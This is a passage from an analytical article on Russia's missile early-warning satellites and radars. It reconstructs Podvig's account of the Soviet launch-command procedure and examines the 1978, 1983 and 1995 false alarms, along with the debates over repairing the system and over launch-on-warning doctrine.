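### Are the Tundra satellites still working?

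Podvig counted four working Tundra satellites in January 2024 and three in March 2025. On 28 December 2025 he wrote on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that only one might still be working. He used the same test as for Oko, looking for regular corrections to the number of revolutions a satellite makes each day. Press reports left out some of his caution. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025), for example, reported that only one of the six was still operational.

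Two other satellite observers disagreed. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a catalogue of spacecraft, found that the longitude where each satellite reaches its highest point had changed little for the four newest satellites, while the two oldest were clearly out of position. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, found the same pattern. The table compares these readings with Podvig's.

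| Satellite | Launched | Podvig's reading in 2025 | McDowell's and Tilley's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2510 | November 2015 | Not working | Off station |
| Cosmos-2518 | May 2017 | Not working | Off station |
| Cosmos-2541 | September 2019 | Last correction in March 2025 | On station |
| Cosmos-2546 | May 2020 | Stopped in October–November 2024 | On station |
| Cosmos-2552 | November 2021 | No clear failure, but a correction seemed overdue | On station |
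| Cosmos-2563 | November 2022 | Failed after a correction in July 2025 | On station |

Tilley also noticed that the four newest satellites had all begun shifting west around September 2025. He suggested that the operators were moving them to positions that would be easier to maintain. He had picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation and found no sign that the satellites were out of control.

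On 1 January 2026 Podvig partly retracted his conclusion, because he found the objections fairly convincing and accepted that he might have written the satellites off too early. But he still thought that a lack of orbital corrections was a bad sign in orbits like these, and that the ground tracks did not look like those of a healthy constellation.

The old test might mislead when applied to Tundra satellites. An Oko satellite had to stay below about 12 degrees, so a small drift could reduce its coverage by hours. A Tundra satellite at 40 degrees or more can drift by several degrees and still have the missile fields in view, so its operators can wait longer before correcting its orbit. Tundra also has small electric thrusters, which Hendrickx thinks probably help counter disturbances to the orbit. If they spread a correction over many revolutions, it would not appear as a sharp jump.

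A fault on the ground could also explain the joint shift west, which weakens it as evidence. The fire in 2001 made several satellites start drifting together. The radio signals count against a ground fault, but they show only that the satellites have power and are transmitting, not that their infrared cameras work. McDowell and Tilley have shown that the missing corrections do not prove failure, but their evidence does not establish that Russia has four satellites able to detect a missile.

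Podvig expected the situation to become clearer within a few months, but he has published no further post on the satellites. His *Early warning* page says that four may have been operational as of January 2026 and that four should be able to provide continuous coverage, though reliable detection would probably need the full ten. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2552* lists the satellite's orbital period as 717.7 minutes on 25 June 2026, so it was still making almost exactly two revolutions a day. The site labels it "active", but a single reading cannot show whether anyone is controlling it. In October, Sputnik's *Russian Aerospace Forces Create Global Space Control System* (2026) quoted the defence ministry as saying that the Space Forces were operating a system for "orbital and radar monitoring of missile-threat directions". The ministry did not give the number of satellites.

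There is no sign of a seventh Tundra launch. Next Spaceflight, a launch schedule, lists the next one as "no earlier than 2026". In April 2026 Russia launched a rocket from Plesetsk towards an orbit at an inclination Tundra satellites use, but RussianSpaceWeb linked the flight to a Meridian communications satellite. The flight also used a Soyuz-2.1a rocket, whereas Tundra satellites fly on the Soyuz-2.1b.

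Podvig's 2002 forecast has proved more accurate for the satellites than for the radars, although he thought the satellites had better prospects. He wrote that a constellation of about ten might be beyond Russia's means. Satellites need regular replacement, whereas a radar can work for decades. Hendrickx gives Tundra satellites a design life of at least 7.5 years, so keeping ten in orbit would take about four launches every three years. Russia launched six in the seven years to November 2022, a rate that would sustain about six satellites, and has launched none in the four years since.

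## False alarms and what an alarm could set in motion

A false report of an attack is dangerous only if somebody acts on it. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) described the procedure he thinks the Soviet Union would have followed after an alarm and compared the known false alarms with it. He concluded that they could have led at most to a preliminary command, which makes a launch physically possible but does not order one.

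### From alarm to launch order

In peacetime the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig reconstructs the steps that would have changed this:

1. Computers in the early-warning system generate an alarm and classify it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. The command centre of the early-warning army assesses the alarm and reports to the Air Defence Forces, which report to the General Staff. Some alarms probably go all the way up automatically, and the assessments follow.
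3. The duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call over a dedicated network called Kavkaz. The call probably has to include the General Secretary (now the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
4. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", known in Russian as Cheget.
5. The General Staff waits for confirmation, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
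6. The leaders can then order a launch or decide against it. They might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident and not responded.

An attack could kill the leaders while they waited. The preliminary command therefore also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's command post. It could send the order through Perimeter, a system of command missiles that could transmit it directly to the silos. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed making this response automatic, an arrangement often called the Dead Hand. Podvig says the documents show that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated automatically.

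The weak point is that the wait for explosions was a rule that no physical lock enforced. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed launch on warning. Once the leaders had sent the preliminary command, the forces could carry out a launch order whether or not anything had exploded. A false alarm that led the leaders to send that command would have removed an important safeguard, even if nobody then ordered a launch.

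Podvig has little evidence for the procedure. Most of it comes from *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003), a book by Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces. The rest comes largely from Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. Khromov gave Podvig an interview in 2002 and wrote comments in a copy of Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces. In one comment, Khromov wrote that leaders could order a launch under attack only after the first nuclear explosions on their own territory.

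Yarynich also uses "preliminary command" for a different order, one that raises the alert level, so Podvig had to match up the terms himself. Podvig cites Soviet documents on particular points, but none that sets out the whole procedure. He says there is no reliable information about who has to be on the conference call.

Still, both insiders describe a system that waited for explosions, and Soviet spending fits their account. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began an expensive programme to harden its missiles and command links, so that a missile could be launched even after warheads had hit the neighbouring silos. It would have had much less need for this if it had been sure of launching before the first impact. The programme is evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to wait, but its leaders might still have chosen to launch earlier.

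### Training data and a mistaken order

On 13 January 1978 a senior party official visited a radar site in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the system, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. A similar error occurred in March 1979, when the system processed an American missile trajectory meant for calibration as if it were real.

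Neither alarm started the launch procedure, which supports Podvig's view that the General Staff did not rush to act on warnings. But the 1978 case suggests that the system could be slow to correct mistakes. People at the radar site knew they were running a demonstration, yet the alarm lasted until seven minutes before the supposed impact.

Podvig also describes a mid-1970s malfunction in the system that transmitted orders to the missile forces. It sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. One division obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

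### September 1983

The best-known false alarm came from the Oko satellites shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Podvig writes in his working paper that seven of the satellites were in service at the time. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, gave the number as nine in 2000, but the launch and failure dates Podvig published in 2002 support seven.

The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. It classified them as a missile attack and automatically alerted the early-warning army. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control station. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual images from the satellite did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

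He later gave other reasons for his decision. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in such a tense period, and that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles. The satellite system was also new, and he knew that it produced false alarms.

A high-level commission investigated and reported to the defence minister. It reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting conditions. Forden and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that near the equinox the satellite, the sun and the missile fields at Malmstrom in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors. This does not fit the time of day, because just after midnight in Moscow it was early afternoon in Montana, with the sun about 40 degrees above the horizon. Level clouds would have reflected the light upwards at the same angle, well above the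 satellite, which was near the horizon as seen from the missile fields. The commission's broader finding does not depend on this explanation.

In Podvig's account, a satellite computer could not order preparations for retaliation, because only the national leadership could authorise the preliminary command. The usual version of the story is that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Russia Matters, for example, describes a counter-strike as the natural Soviet response and credits his decision with preventing it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word "LAUNCH" on the screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation.

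Podvig thinks Petrov made the right call and deserves the praise, but that he did not avert a war. Three higher command centres still had to assess the alarm, and Podvig believes they would have recognised it as false. He has found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it. He concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who campaigned to take nuclear missiles off high alert, disagreed. He thought Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only minutes to decide. Surf Wiki's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* cites his view that the incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

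Podvig replies that the leaders did not have to decide in those minutes, because they could send the preliminary command and wait. About 20 minutes after the first alarm, and before any explosion, the radars would also have shown that nothing was coming, since real ICBMs would have been in view by then. Blair is right only if the leaders would have acted on the satellite data alone or kept believing it after the radars contradicted it.

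That is less far-fetched if the leaders already expected an attack. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, and Forden and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders worried that Able Archer, a NATO exercise planned for later that autumn, was a cover for an invasion. Podvig points out that even then Petrov did not find a massive first strike credible, but the Soviet leaders might not have shared one officer's judgement. What we know of the procedure favours Podvig, but we know only what the leaders were supposed to do, and Blair worried that frightened people would do something else.

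### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and reached an altitude of about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of the early-warning radar at Olenegorsk.

Forden and colleagues worked out why the radar's computers could have misidentified the rocket as a Trident missile fired from a submarine. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The burnt-out third stage then coasted into view behind the fourth. Its speed and its distance from the fourth stage were about the same as those of a Trident's discarded first stage following the missile. The rocket also shed its nosecone at a height and speed similar to a Trident's.

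The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radar just before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues thought Russia's leaders ruled this out because their satellites, then at full strength, showed no launches from the American missile fields.

Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the alarm most likely occurred because the notification never reached the radar operators. The Black Brant XII was also much larger than any rocket previously launched from Andøya. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

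The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear suitcase during the incident. Podvig doubts it, because no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed that the terminals were active on 25 January. He also cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch, but it comes from a private message that Blair sent him in 2014, which other researchers cannot check. Podvig adds that even if the leaders held a conference call, no account suggests that they sent the preliminary command.

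Podvig has become more cautious about how far the alarm went. The 2000 article he wrote with Forden and Postol treated Yeltsin's direct involvement in the decision not to retaliate as fact. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, a short 2005 article from Stanford FSI, said the alarm had apparently reached the political leadership. By 2025, Podvig said only that information about the launch seems to have reached some command centre in Moscow. If that is all that happened, the incident shows that a harmless rocket could set off an alarm, but not how a president would respond to one.

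### Would repairs make an accident less likely?

Forden and colleagues drew a different lesson from the 1995 alarm, arguing that by 2000 Russia had too few working satellites to help its leaders dismiss another like it.

Forden and colleagues discussed several ways for the United States to help Russia. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that sending Russia filtered data from American warning satellites would cost about $5 million over the first five years. Launching seven early-warning satellites that Russia had built but never put into orbit would cost the United States about $200 million. The United States could also help build or finish two radars, or install video cameras at both countries' missile fields. Forden and colleagues noted that Russia might not trust American data, since the United States would be unlikely to send accurate information if it were launching a surprise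 attack.

In a May 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, Forden argued at greater length for improving the Russian system. Two months later, in *The Russian Early-Warning System*, a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Podvig (2001) asked in his subtitle whether a broken system should be fixed at all. Podvig (2005) answered in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* that the system "is broken, so don't fix it".

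His main reason was that operators who distrust a system are less likely to act on its mistakes. In 2006 Podvig added that new sensors and data links could cause confusion. If a sensor beside an American silo reported nothing, for instance, Russian officers might suspect someone had tampered with it. If one country's system detected an attack and the other country's data did not show it, sharing the data could deepen mistrust. He also thought governments might take more risks in a crisis if they believed a good warning system would help them manage it.

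Podvig wanted both countries to take early warning out of the launch decision and keep their missiles off alert most of the time. He thought they should do this secretly, so that neither side could tell when the other was vulnerable and a crisis would not set off a visible race to put missiles back on alert.

The history of false alarms gives each side some support. Podvig's 2005 memo contrasted the American training-tape incident of 1979, in which satellite data exposed the error, with similar Soviet incidents, in which the doubts came mainly from operators. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes another American alarm in 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced random counts of attacking missiles. Officials again checked the raw sensor data and found no launches.

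These American cases support Forden's argument, because the officials needed working sensors to find the mistake. Even Petrov relied on more than distrust, since he had visual images that failed to confirm the launches. Podvig's objections are more convincing against shared data, which each side would have reason to doubt in a crisis, than against a second, independent Russian sensor.

No one has tested Podvig's warning about a sudden repair. Russia instead rebuilt its radar network on its own over more than a decade, which gave operators time to learn how far they could trust it. Podvig had considered that kind of gradual improvement less dangerous.

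### What Podvig thought Russia used warning for

The case against repair depends on how much Russia relied on early warning, and Podvig's answers have varied. In January 2003, Podvig wrote that launch on warning had never been the Soviet Union's primary option. But the 2005 memo said that the Soviet military had tried and failed to achieve it, and that the United States and Russia still "seem to rely on this option". The short Stanford article named the two Cold War powers as the only nuclear states to have implemented launch on warning.

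In the 2006 paper, Podvig wrote that Russia could not and did not rely on early warning to launch its missiles in peacetime. In a crisis, he wrote, it did seem to have that option, which he called "most certainly the primary mission of the system". The texts of 2005 and 2006 therefore still assumed that launch on warning was part of Soviet and Russian planning, at least for a crisis. The more the autumn of 1983 resembled a crisis, the closer Podvig's 2006 position comes to Blair's.

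In 2019 he dropped the exception for a crisis. He held that the Soviet Union had never relied on launch on warning and would have waited for nuclear explosions before deciding to retaliate. He based this on Khromov's handwritten notes, which also explain some of the earlier confusion. Writers had often translated *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch on warning, but Khromov used it for a launch after the first warheads had landed.

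This was mostly a new reading of old evidence. Khromov died in 2007, so his notes were at least 12 years old when Podvig published them, and Podvig had already cited Yarynich's book in 2006. The later reading fits the two insiders' descriptions better, but Podvig has not explained why he was so sure in 2006 that the system's main purpose was launch on warning in a crisis.

His 2025 paper supports the later view with some history. In the late 1960s rival missile designers argued over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission recommended that the Soviet Union rely on retaliating after riding out an attack, and the idea of launching on warning was not adopted. Podvig gives two main reasons why launch on warning did not become the primary option. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and Soviet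 radars could not detect an attack early enough.

### The doctrines of 2020 and 2024

Russia's published doctrine now explicitly mentions launch on warning. The June 2020 version allows the use of nuclear weapons when Russia receives "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking it or its allies. The November 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other means of air and space attack, and does not explicitly require that the attack be nuclear.

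Podvig accepts that this wording clearly allows a launch based only on early-warning data. But he thinks Russia may have included it to make a potential attacker less certain of the outcome, and that it does not show launch on warning is the preferred option. He does not know whether the command procedure has changed, but he expects it still works in basically the same way because the key factors behind the Soviet choice "remain unchanged".

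This is true of geography but not of accuracy. The Trident D-5 is accurate enough to destroy silos, so Russia has more reason to launch early than the Soviet Union had in the 1970s. But Russia also has mobile missiles, some of which would probably survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers are assumed to survive an attack, though these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

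Russia published the 2020 doctrine after rebuilding most of its radar network and weeks after launching its fourth Tundra satellite. The timing fits Podvig's warning that people would trust a better system more, but it is weak evidence that Russian commanders have changed their plans.

Podvig is more worried than he was in 2002, when he put the chance of a warning error leading to a launch at virtually nil. He writes that a move to a launch-on-warning posture would definitely make false alarms more dangerous, and that the potential for a catastrophic misunderstanding is higher than it has been in decades.
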